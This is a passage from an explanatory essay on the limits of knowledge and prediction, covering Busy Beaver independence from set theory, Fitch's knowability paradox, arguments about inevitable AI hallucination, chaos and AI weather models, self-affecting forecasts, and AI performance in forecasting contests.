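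For some larger machines, the value of S(*n*) is known to be impossible to prove, not just difficult, using the standard axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). Nearly all of mathematics can be derived from these axioms. One can build a Turing machine that works through every possible proof in ZF and stops only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops. If ZF could prove the value of S(*n*) for a machine of that size, it could also prove that the machine runs for more than S(*n*) steps, and therefore that it never stops and ZF is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

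In 2016, Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle. It had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was down to 432 states by August 2025, and four new machines brought it to 215 within eleven days in October 2026. Claude helped to write the computer-checked proof for the last of these machines.

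| States | Busy Beaver number | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 6, 21 and 107 | Proofs exist for all four, the last from 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | Proof completed in 2024 |
| 6 | Unknown; larger than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below | 608 machines unsolved |
| 7 to 214 | Unknown | Nobody knows how many of these values, if any, ZF can prove |
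| 215 and above | Unknown | ZF cannot prove the value, if ZF is consistent |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF already fails at 20 states. The truth could be anywhere from 6 to 215.

### A search that cannot foresee its own end

Suppose an AI system has spent a week looking for a proof of some claim and has found nothing. It has no general method for deciding whether to carry on, again because of the halting problem.

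Suber's *Gödel's Proof* explains that a computer can always check whether a text is a proof, but usually cannot test whether a statement has one. Suppose, then, that the system checks all possible texts in order of length and stops when it finds a proof of its claim. Suppose also that its axioms prove only truths and are strong enough to record each step a program takes.

The system can be given the claim "this program stops" for any program. If the program stops, a record of its run proves the claim, and the search will find that proof. If the program never stops, the claim is false and has no proof, so the search never ends. The search therefore ends if and only if the program stops. A method that could tell in advance whether any such search would end could also predict whether any program would stop.

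bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* has an even more pointed case, a machine that searches for a proof that it will itself never stop, and stops if it finds one. If it ever stopped, it would have found a proof of something false. Since the axioms prove only truths, the machine never stops, and they contain no proof that it never does.

A system can still know a lot about its own searches. If it disproves a claim and its axioms are consistent, it knows that no proof of the claim will turn up. It can also limit the search, for example to proofs of under a thousand lines, each of bounded length. A finite search can settle whether such a proof exists, if there is time to finish it. The system can then reliably report that it found no proof within the limit, but it needs a separate argument to show that there is no proof at all.

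### If every truth can be known, every truth is known

Gödel's theorem is about proof from axioms, but people also learn things by looking, measuring and asking. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published an argument that applies to knowledge of every kind. Alonzo Church had sent it to him in 1945 as an anonymous referee.

The argument's target is the *knowability principle*, which says that every truth could be known by someone at some time. Verificationists and other philosophers who tie truth to the possibility of finding out are committed to something like it. Bjerring (2011), in *Review of Joe Salerno’s (ed) New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, gives an example of a truth that probably nobody will ever know. Either a particular fly in the Australian desert lost a wing on 4 April 1444, or it did not. Let *p* be whichever is true, and let K*p* mean that somebody, at some time, knows *p*.

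1. Suppose that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it: *p* ∧ ¬K*p*.
2. By the knowability principle, somebody could know the whole of line 1. So K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) is possible.
3. Imagine that somebody does know it. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so K*p* and K¬K*p*.
4. Only truths can be known, so K¬K*p* gives ¬K*p*.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other (K*p* and ¬K*p*). So nobody could know the whole of line 1, whatever the world were like.
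6. Line 5 contradicts line 2. So if the knowability principle holds, line 1 is false for every *p*, and there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
7. Therefore, if *p* is true, somebody at some time knows it: *p* → K*p*.

Since nobody thinks that people know every truth, the usual response is to conclude from the argument that some truths are unknowable. The unknowable truth is the combination in line 1, and *p* itself may be quite ordinary. A traveller standing there in 1444 could have seen what happened to the fly, but then the combination would have been false, because someone would have known.

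Defenders of the principle have tried to block the argument at several points. Some restrict the principle. Neil Tennant, for example, applies it only to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes line 1 and so stops the argument at line 2. Critics complain that this merely exempts the counterexample. The restriction still has some appeal, because the principle was meant for facts such as the fly's wing, and a claim that nobody will ever know a fact is rather different.

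Other defenders change the logic. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer because it ties truth to proof, does not allow the step from "not not K*p*" to K*p*. It accepts line 6, which says that if *p* is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it, but not line 7. This weaker result still implies that if nobody ever knows that the fly lost its wing, then it didn't lose it. It also implies that if nobody ever knows that the fly didn't lose its wing, then it is not true that it didn't. An intuitionist who keeps the principle therefore cannot consistently say that nobody will ever know either way, although most of us would say that.

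Church suggested two more ways to avoid the result. One is to deny that someone who knows two things together knows each of them, which seems hard to accept. The other is to divide knowledge into levels, so that somebody can know at the second level that nobody knows *p* at the first. Lines 3 and 4 then no longer contradict each other, but the levels need some justification other than that they avoid the result.

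The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* reports that Timothy Williamson calls the argument an "embarrassment" to certain theories of truth but denies that it is a paradox. Jonathan Kvanvig, and Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, think there is still something to explain. The claim that every truth *can* be known (the knowability principle) sounds far more modest than the claim that every truth *is* known, so it is strange that the second follows from the first in a few lines of logic. Williamson's attitude seems more natural for a reader who isn't committed to the knowability principle.

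### Truths that nobody can name

Nicholas Rescher's *Unknowability* (2009) distinguishes three sources of unknowable truth. *Logical* unknowability follows from the logic of knowledge itself, as in Fitch's argument; *conceptual* unknowability follows from the concepts involved; and *in-principle* unknowability follows from fundamental principles, including the laws of nature.

There are surely many facts that nobody ever thinks of, but nobody can give an example, because giving one would mean thinking of it. The fly example is different because we can state both possibilities and know that one of them is true, though we can't say which.

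Some facts may be impossible to state. Georg Cantor's *diagonal argument* shows that no list, even an endless one, can contain every endless series of coin tosses. For any such list, we can build a missing series by making its first toss the opposite of the first toss in the first series, its second toss the opposite of the second toss in the second series, and so on. The new series differs from every series on the list in at least one place. But all the finite texts in a language can be put in a list, shortest first. So there are more series than texts, and some series have no description in that language.

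No user will ever ask an AI system about a series that no text can describe, so these truths don't affect how far its answers can be trusted. Facts that nobody has thought of matter more, because somebody may think of them later. The airport closure that a route planner never considered was one such fact.

### What the theorems leave open

The halting proof shows that no single method gives the right verdict on every program, but it doesn't show that there is a particular program whose behaviour no method can settle. Any one program either stops or never stops, so either a trivial program that always prints "it stops" or one that always prints "it never stops" gives the right answer for it. We may have no way to tell which of the two is right.

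People have often mistaken a hard question for an impossible one. Blanchard and colleagues give two examples. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the Busy Beaver numbers, called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present". In 1990 Allen Brady, who had by then proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove that the five-state value is 47,176,870, but a proof came 34 years later.

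Even a proof that a statement is unprovable applies only to a particular set of axioms. ZF cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs for ever, but ZF with the added axiom "ZF is consistent" can prove this immediately. But one has to trust the new axiom, and the enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own.

John Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be superior to machines, because people can see that the statement a system cannot prove is true. But a person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and the system can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent. People are also not especially good at recognising consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

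The trick in the halting proof can also catch people. If a friend has to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", either answer will be wrong, though anyone listening can see the right answer once she has spoken. People disagree about whether a computer could carry out all human thought. If one could, the halting theorem applies to human thought too, and no one has been shown to be able to predict whether any given program will halt.

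*Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial in The Indian Express, suggested that Gödel's theorems might limit what AI can do. It granted that language models rest on probability and statistics, but argued that these are formal systems too. The inference is weak because Gödel's theorem limits what follows from fixed axioms, and a chat system's replies are not deductions from axioms. A chat system can state an unprovable truth, just as it can state a falsehood. The theorem does apply when a model writes proofs for Lean to check, but it applies equally to a mathematician who uses Lean. *Gödel's Theorem*, a web page about common misreadings of the result, adds that deduction from axioms is far from our only source of knowledge and is uncommon even in the sciences.

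### Do these proofs make hallucination inevitable?

Several papers have nonetheless used the diagonal argument to draw a conclusion about language models. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) is the best known. Its core argument numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbers all possible prompts the same way. It then defines a set of "correct" answers, called the ground truth, in which the correct answer to prompt 0 is something other than model 0's reply, the correct answer to prompt 1 is something other than model 1's reply, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one prompt.

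The result is stronger if the correct answer to each prompt must differ from the replies of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong about prompt 5 and every later prompt. Xu and colleagues accordingly prove that every model in such a list hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from these results that no model can be entirely free of hallucination, and that developers should aim to reduce and manage it.

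This proof is valid for a list of models that a computer can generate. But it constructs its ground truth to differ from the models' outputs, so that truth has nothing to do with facts such as Dante's birthplace or the price of cinema tickets. For any finite set of real questions with known answers, a lookup table gets everything right.

Some later versions also claim too much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that because the computable models can be numbered, a computer can list them all and work out the resulting ground truth. This cannot be right if "model" covers every program that always gives an answer. The program that works out the ground truth would then be on the list, say at number 12, and its answer to prompt 12 would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the claim to lists that a computer can generate, or to one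 model at a time.

The more important objection is that a model may abstain. In these proofs, any output that isn't among the correct answers is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one unless the ground truth accepts it. If only false statements count, the theorem no longer follows, because a program that replies "I don't know" to every prompt never hallucinates. Such a program is useless, but it refutes the claim that every possible model must state falsehoods.

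*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) rules out this option by definition, counting silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. The model does fail at this task, but so would anyone, because the request is defective. A model that replies "Nobody can do that, because producing the sentence would show that they could" gives a true and useful answer.

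Another answer to Xu and colleagues, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts their definition and considers how often the errors would occur. It proves a stronger theorem than theirs, with a single ground truth on which every model fails infinitely often. It also argues that this need not matter much, because infinitely many prompts can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that went wrong on every prompt longer than a billion words, and on no others, would make infinitely many errors that no user would ever see.

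The halting problem shows most clearly how the diagonal argument forces a system that is never wrong to leave some questions unanswered. A cautious checker could examine any program and reply "stops", "never stops" or "I don't know", with the first two replies always correct. Such a checker is easy to build. For example, it could run the program for a minute, then reply "stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't. But someone could then write a program, Contrary, that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the reply is "stops", and stops if the reply is either of the others. Both "stops" and "never stops" would be wrong, so the checker has to reply "I don't know". Contrary then stops, as anyone who trusts the checker never to be wrong can work out.

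So a system that always replies and never errs about programs must sometimes reply that it does not know, even when an onlooker can answer the question. The theorem does not force it to guess. The mistakes that models make in tests, such as calculating a dose for a dog whose weight is missing, instead have a statistical explanation in how developers train and score models.

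## Questions the world keeps open: limits of prediction

A person or an AI system can only forecast whether it will rain in Leeds three weeks from today. No theorem rules out knowing the answer, but the question stops at the fourth check because the day has not come yet. Astronomers can time an eclipse to within minutes, centuries ahead, but for the rain in Leeds, nobody can do much better than the average for the time of year. Before relying on a forecast, it helps to know what makes its subject hard to predict, and whether better data, a faster computer or a cleverer forecaster would make it easier.

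### How a small error ends a forecast

A system has *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* if two almost identical starting states soon develop quite differently. In the simplest case the difference between them grows exponentially, so it doubles in a fixed time. A forecast starts from a measured state, which always differs slightly from the true one, and its error grows in the same way. It stays useful for a time of about

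T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- *T* is how long the forecast lasts.
- *δ* is the error in the starting state.
- *Δ* is the largest error that the user can tolerate.
- *λ*, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which errors grow. If they double every *D* days, λ is 0.69/*D*.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that errors double every two days and can grow a hundredfold before the forecast becomes useless. The growth rate λ is then about 0.35 per day and ln 100 is about 4.6, so the forecast lasts 4.6/0.35, or about 13 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would let the error grow 100,000-fold, and the forecast would last about 33 days, 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. The forecast can be extended without limit, but each extra day takes more effort than the one before.

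In some systems, even extremely accurate measurements allow prediction only a short way ahead. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not work out, describes a classroom calculation about an ideal billiard table where an error in a ball's direction grows tenfold with each collision. An initial error of one part in 10<sup>100</sup> ruins the prediction after about a hundred collisions. The essay also reports an argument by the physicist Michael Berry that a forecaster who ignores the gravity of people standing near the table cannot predict the paths of ideal balls beyond six or seven collisions.

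### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds faster still. The formula leaves out this difference because it assumes one doubling rate for errors of every size. In 1969 Lorenz argued that a flow with so many scales could have a time limit on prediction that no improvement in measurement would extend.

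Palmer (2024) gives a simple version of the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres across in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days, and a bigger computer allows boxes half the size. The model can now follow smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the smaller boxes add only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, gets closer to 14 days but never passes it. Lorenz himself calculated that the limit of prediction was about an hour for a cumulus cloud, a few days for a weather system and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

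Physicists who study turbulence have a formula for this case too. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, derive roughly

T ≈ T<sub>0</sub> (Δ² − δ²) / U<sub>0</sub>²

where U<sub>0</sub> is the typical speed of the largest swirls and T<sub>0</sub> is the time that one of them takes to turn over. Here δ and Δ are errors in speed. If the user can tolerate an error as large as U<sub>0</sub> and the starting error is a tenth of that, the forecast lasts 0.99 T<sub>0</sub>. Better measurement can then add about 1%, compared with the 20 days in the earlier example.

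This formula fails once the error is smaller than the speed of the smallest swirls. Below that speed, errors grow exponentially again, so a forecaster could in principle gain more time by measuring more accurately. But the growth is so fast that, with Valadão and colleagues' figures for ordinary wind, adding one more T<sub>0</sub> would mean shrinking the error by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the error became that small, the random motion of the air's molecules, which nobody can measure, would disturb the flow.

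Palmer points out that nobody had proved Lorenz's limit for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. There is also some doubt about how much the limit matters in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. They suggest that such errors may often spoil a forecast before any error has had time to spread from the smallest eddies to larger scales.

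### What AI weather models say about the two weeks

An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its present state. Repeating this step gives a longer forecast. These models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power, so researchers have used them to re-examine the two-week limit.

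In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to forecast the weather of 2020 retrospectively. After each run, they compared the result with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and ran the model again, many times over. They report that this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86% for 732 starting times. For a smaller set of 61 starting times, fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33.

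Nobody can fit starting states this way for a forecast of next month, because the fitting requires next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that good starting states exist. I would be cautious even about that claim, or at least about what it implies, because the 27.5 days of useful forecasts all fall within the 32 days to which the starting states were fitted.

A starting state chosen with knowledge of the outcome can contain information about that outcome. However, a starting state has only about 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as the numbers it has to match, so much of the accuracy must come from how well the model represents the weather. But the same starting states reduced the four-day error by only 21% in a different model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment was evidently compensating for GraphCast's faults.

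A more basic difficulty is that the AI models lack the process behind Lorenz's limit. In an experiment that Palmer describes, Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. These tiny errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, later tested several more AI models and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit, and others showed one only because of rounding noise in the computer. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in four recent models, where errors spread to larger scales but the models poorly capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

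Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data record the atmosphere at intervals of hours on a coarse grid, which leaves out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well and had no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like that of the real equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

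They found the same trade-off in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, because tiny errors grew fast. (Some of that drop may instead come from the model's own errors, which can build up over 24 steps a day rather than one.) If this explanation is right, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without having to follow them.

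Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may hardly affect the large patterns in the real atmosphere either, in which case the missing error growth is not a flaw in the models. The experiments so far can't settle this, because a model without the small motions can't show what effect they would have. Neither interpretation helps anyone forecast rain in Leeds three weeks from now.

### Chance in single atoms

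Hospitals treat some thyroid conditions with iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days. Each atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that time, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability. Two atoms in exactly the same state can decay weeks apart. Better measurement would not help predict when each will decay because, according to the standard theory, the atoms have no further properties that determine it.

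The atoms might still differ in some way that physicists haven't discovered. In 1964 John Bell showed that hidden differences would keep certain correlations between distant particles within a fixed limit, if no influence travels faster than light and the experimenter's choice of measurement is independent of the particles. Experiments have repeatedly found correlations above that limit, but a theory can keep hidden differences by giving up one of those conditions. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles have exact positions that determine every outcome, and distant particles can affect each other instantly.

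Bohm's theory may well preserve determinism, but it does little to help a forecaster, because it reproduces the usual probabilities only if nobody can learn the particles' positions precisely enough to make better predictions. This limit doesn't affect most practical questions, because they concern huge numbers of atoms. Out of a million iodine-131 atoms, about 500,000 will be left after eight days, and the actual number will very probably be within 1,500 of that.

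### Processes with no shortcut

Anyone can work out where a clock's hour hand will be in 1,000 hours without watching it move. Dividing 1,000 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so the hand will be four hours ahead of where it is now. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes, which he called *computationally irreducible*, allow no such shortcut. The only way to learn their outcome is to go through the steps or do a computation that takes about as much work.

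His favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell takes the colour of the left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, and continues with no pattern that anyone has found. Unlike with the halting problem, a computer is certain to reach an answer if asked for the colour of the middle cell in row one million, but it seems to have to work through the earlier rows to get there.

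Wolfram argues that a predictor is itself carrying out a computation. Some very simple systems can, given suitable starting states, carry out any computation that any computer can. A predictor can compute nothing that such a system cannot, so we should not expect it always to work out what the system will do before the system does it.

This limit is weaker than it sounds. *The Structure of Opacity* acknowledges that irreducibility is an expectation about particular natural systems, and that proving no shortcut exists is among the hardest problems in mathematics. Even without a shortcut, a predictor may run faster than the system it predicts, as weather models do. People also seldom want every detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some systems of this kind become predictable at the level of blocks of cells instead of single cells. Similarly, an engineer can calculate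 the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

Chess is a middle case. It is finite, so a complete table of best moves exists in principle, though it would be astronomically large. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a neural network that learned to judge positions from the verdicts of a leading chess program. It reached grandmaster level at fast chess without looking ahead, but remained weaker than the program it had learned from, which does look ahead. The network was a good shortcut but did not replace search, and nobody could have known how good it would be without building it.

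### Predictions that change what they predict

Traffic reports can change the traffic they predict because drivers respond to them, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. Suppose a website predicts how full a beach car park will be, and more people stay at home when the predicted figure is higher. If it predicts 100%, the car park ends up 50% full. If it predicts 40%, the car park ends up 80% full. Both predictions are wrong because people believe them. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can instead come true because people act on it.

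In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be right even when people react to it. If the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. In the car park example, each extra point in the prediction keeps away half a point's worth of cars, so a prediction of *p* per cent produces an actual figure of 100 − *p*/2. The two are equal when *p* is about 67, so the website can publish 67% and be right.

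The solution works only if the forecaster knows how people will respond and their response changes gradually as the forecast changes. Often these conditions don't hold. If everybody stays away when the website shows "full" and comes when it shows "not full", neither forecast can be right. This is the same problem that the perfect predictor has with the program Contrary. The website's operators could still make a correct forecast if they kept it secret.

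AI forecasters may make this more common, since many people could soon act on similar forecasts at once. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of the forecasting company Mantic who thinks AI forecasts probably already have a small impact on financial markets, because some of Mantic's customers use them when trading.

### Facts whose traces are gone

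The past can be as hard to work out as the future. Suppose two cups of tea, one at 80°C and the other at 60°C, are cooling in a room at 20°C, and the difference between their temperatures halves every 20 minutes. After eight hours the difference is about a millionth of a degree, too small for a kitchen thermometer to detect, so measuring the tea no longer reveals which cup was hotter. Calculating backwards from the present temperature magnifies every error in the reading, much as a chaotic system magnifies small differences over time.

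Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a version of this in the weather. They trained one AI model to predict the next day's weather and a similarly built one to work out the previous day's. The first gave useful results up to 9.1 days ahead, and the second only up to 6.5 days back. Even 6.5 days is surprisingly good, because a physics-based model run backwards breaks down almost at once. They attribute the backward model's success to the same coarse training data.

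One reason for optimism is that physics, at the level of single particles, seems never to destroy information. The tea's heat has spread through the room, and in principle its history is still there in the motion of the air and walls, though nobody can collect it. A better reason is that people have often given up on evidence too soon. Researchers now use X-ray scans and machine learning to read scrolls that Vesuvius carbonised in the year 79, without unrolling them. That works because traces of the ink survived. Probably no trace survives of the Australian fly that may have lost a wing in 1444.

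### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper gave a different reason for thinking that we cannot predict some parts of the future in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know only later.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

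The second step rests on the point that predicting the full content of a discovery, with good reasons for thinking it correct, amounts to making the discovery. Someone who had such reasons in 1900 for believing Einstein's general theory of relativity, equations included, would have discovered the theory then rather than predicted it for 1915. Likewise, if a superintelligent system worked out next century's physics tonight, that knowledge would exist tonight.

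Popper's argument does not cover predictions that leave out the content of future knowledge. A person can know that an election result will be available by Friday without knowing who will win. An engineer can extend a trend to predict that batteries will get cheaper without knowing how. Such predictions are often good enough for planning, although trends do not always continue. The argument may show that nobody can predict their own discoveries, but someone who has already made a discovery in private may be able to predict when others will make it.

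### Wolpert's theorem: a predictor inside its own world

David Wolpert, in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), proved a related result about any device that belongs to the world it makes predictions about. He assumes only that there is a set of possible histories of the world, and that in each history the device has a *set-up*, which includes the question it is working on and any data, and reaches a *conclusion*, yes or no. The device can *infer* a fact if, for each question about that fact, there is a set-up that guarantees a correct conclusion. The proof applies whether the device is a computer, a telescope or a person, and whether or not the laws of its world are deterministic.

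The device can never correctly infer whether its own conclusion will be "no". Like the friend asked whether she will answer "no", it is wrong whichever way it answers, so every device has at least one fact it cannot infer. The halting proof uses the same trick, but here it applies to physical facts.

A second result concerns two devices. Suppose that each can infer the other's conclusion, and that any set-up of the first can occur together with any set-up of the second. Then the first can be set up so that its conclusion always matches the second's, and the second so that its conclusion is always the opposite of the first's. These set-ups can occur together, but the two conclusions would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. So two such devices, such as rival trading firms that each hope to foresee the other's every move, cannot both predict each other perfectly.

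The theorem is hard to apply because the failure it guarantees is contrived, since people don't use a forecasting system to predict its own next reply. The theorem doesn't rule out a device that is right about every eclipse, election and football match, as long as the results don't depend on its conclusion in a way that makes the conclusion false. It becomes relevant when they do, as with the car park.

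### How far can anyone forecast human affairs?

Elections, wars and product launches combine several of these difficulties, and nobody has an equation for predicting them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think much of the uncertainty is irreducible. If the best people are already close to the limit, even a far more intelligent system has little room to do better.

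To test this, we need a way to score forecasts. The usual one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. For a forecast of 80% for rain:

- It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and researchers average the score over many questions. Someone who always replies "50%" gets 0.25.

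The score also shows what irreducible uncertainty means. Suppose that rain has an 80% chance and that no measurement could improve on that forecast. A forecaster who correctly says 80% every time will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 90% to appear more certain would worsen the average to 0.17. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to average below 0.16 on such questions. For elections and wars, nobody knows the lowest possible score.

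Until recently, AI systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. AI seems to have improved faster than projected. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on ForecastBench, its continually updated test on real-world questions. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable.

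On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds entered and that AIs also came second and fifth. Entrants answered questions that would resolve by September, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

This is strong evidence that language models can forecast, but it is not yet evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not greatly exceed trained people. We would expect parity if both had reached the same limit or if AI systems were on their way past people, and a single measurement can't distinguish the two. A tournament win is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance plays a large part in who comes first among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future, whose author works with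 the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. A Preseen developer turned $35 into about $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months, but this tells us very little, because it was the sixth-best return in that market's history and newspapers don't report on the people who lost their money.

There is one older finding that makes me doubt the premise about people being near the limit.

 

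According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit of prediction, and there is no evidence that the best ones have reached it. A large, lasting gap between AI systems and teams of top forecasters on the same questions would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but nobody has reported one so far.

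AI could also greatly change forecasting without being more accurate. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the paper's author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A company that could never afford a team of experts for all its small decisions may be able to afford AI forecasts for them.

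### Tests on past events, and questions of cause

To test a forecasting system without waiting months for the answers, developers give it questions about past events and a snapshot of the news from before each event. They can ask the same question repeatedly with different instructions, whereas a human forecaster would remember the result. The test works only if the answer is absent from everything the system has access to.

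The answer can leak in through the model's training data, and Qian and colleagues found with past economic figures that telling the model to ignore it does not help. It can also leak through the snapshot, for example when a website adds a correction or a "related stories" link to an article months after its original date. Even a small leak can make a score misleading. Suppose a system averages 0.20 on questions it has to predict. If it has already seen the answers to a tenth of the questions in a test and gets those perfectly right, its average improves to 0.18, though it is no better at predicting. Live contests such as the Metaculus Cup avoid the problem because nobody has the answers when the forecasts come in. A record of live forecasts is therefore better evidence for a buyer than a high score on past events.

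Most questions in live contests are about whether something will happen, but people making a decision usually want to know what would happen *if* they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI systems were still worse at this than the best people, and were preparing a new test.

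Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether the condition causes the outcome. Suppose that share prices usually fall when the opposition wins an election. That could be because investors dislike the opposition, or because recessions both lower share prices and turn voters against the government. The forecast "if the opposition wins, prices will probably fall" is correct either way, but only in the first case would a different election result have prevented the fall. The same election never happens twice with different winners, so no record of past forecasts can show directly which explanation is right. Researchers can at least test a drug or a teaching method by giving it to some people and not to others, and then waiting to see what happens.

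## Facts that take time to learn

A fact is *not yet knowable* if nobody can establish it until some process in the world has finished. One example is the ten-year effect of a drug that a hospital first gives today. Even a very intelligent AI system would have to wait for such facts. People have argued for years about how much this would slow it down, and the answer depends on which processes it has to wait for.

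### Four reasons for waiting

- *The process itself is slow.* A distiller who fills a cask this spring cannot taste the whisky at twelve years old until twelve years from now. Human ageing and the long-term effects of drugs are similar.
- *The events are rare.* If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 each year, a doctor with 500 patients on the drug will see about one case every 20 years.
- *Each test depends on the last.* A baker working on a new bread has to taste Monday's loaf before deciding what to change on Tuesday.
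- *Somebody has to build the equipment.* The physicists who found the Higgs boson in 2012 needed the Large Hadron Collider, which took about ten years to build.

Doing more work in parallel helps most when events are rare. If a side effect affects about one in 10,000 patients a year, twenty doctors with 500 patients each will together see about one case a year.

Running tests at the same time sometimes helps even when each test would normally depend on the result of the last. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0°C and 100°C a glue fails, and each test takes a day. If she starts at 50°C and halves the remaining range each day, she needs seven days. With about a hundred samples and a hundred ovens, she can test every whole degree at once and finish in one day. This works because she can list all the useful tests in advance. The baker may not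 be able to do that, because Monday's loaf may have a fault he had never thought of.

Extra builders can finish a laboratory sooner, but only up to a point, because concrete takes weeks to harden however many people pour it, while extra casks don't make whisky mature any sooner.

### Trading people for time

When a harm is rare, statisticians can calculate how many extra people a study needs to make up for following them for less time. They count in *person-years*. One person-year is one person followed for a year, or twelve people followed for a month.

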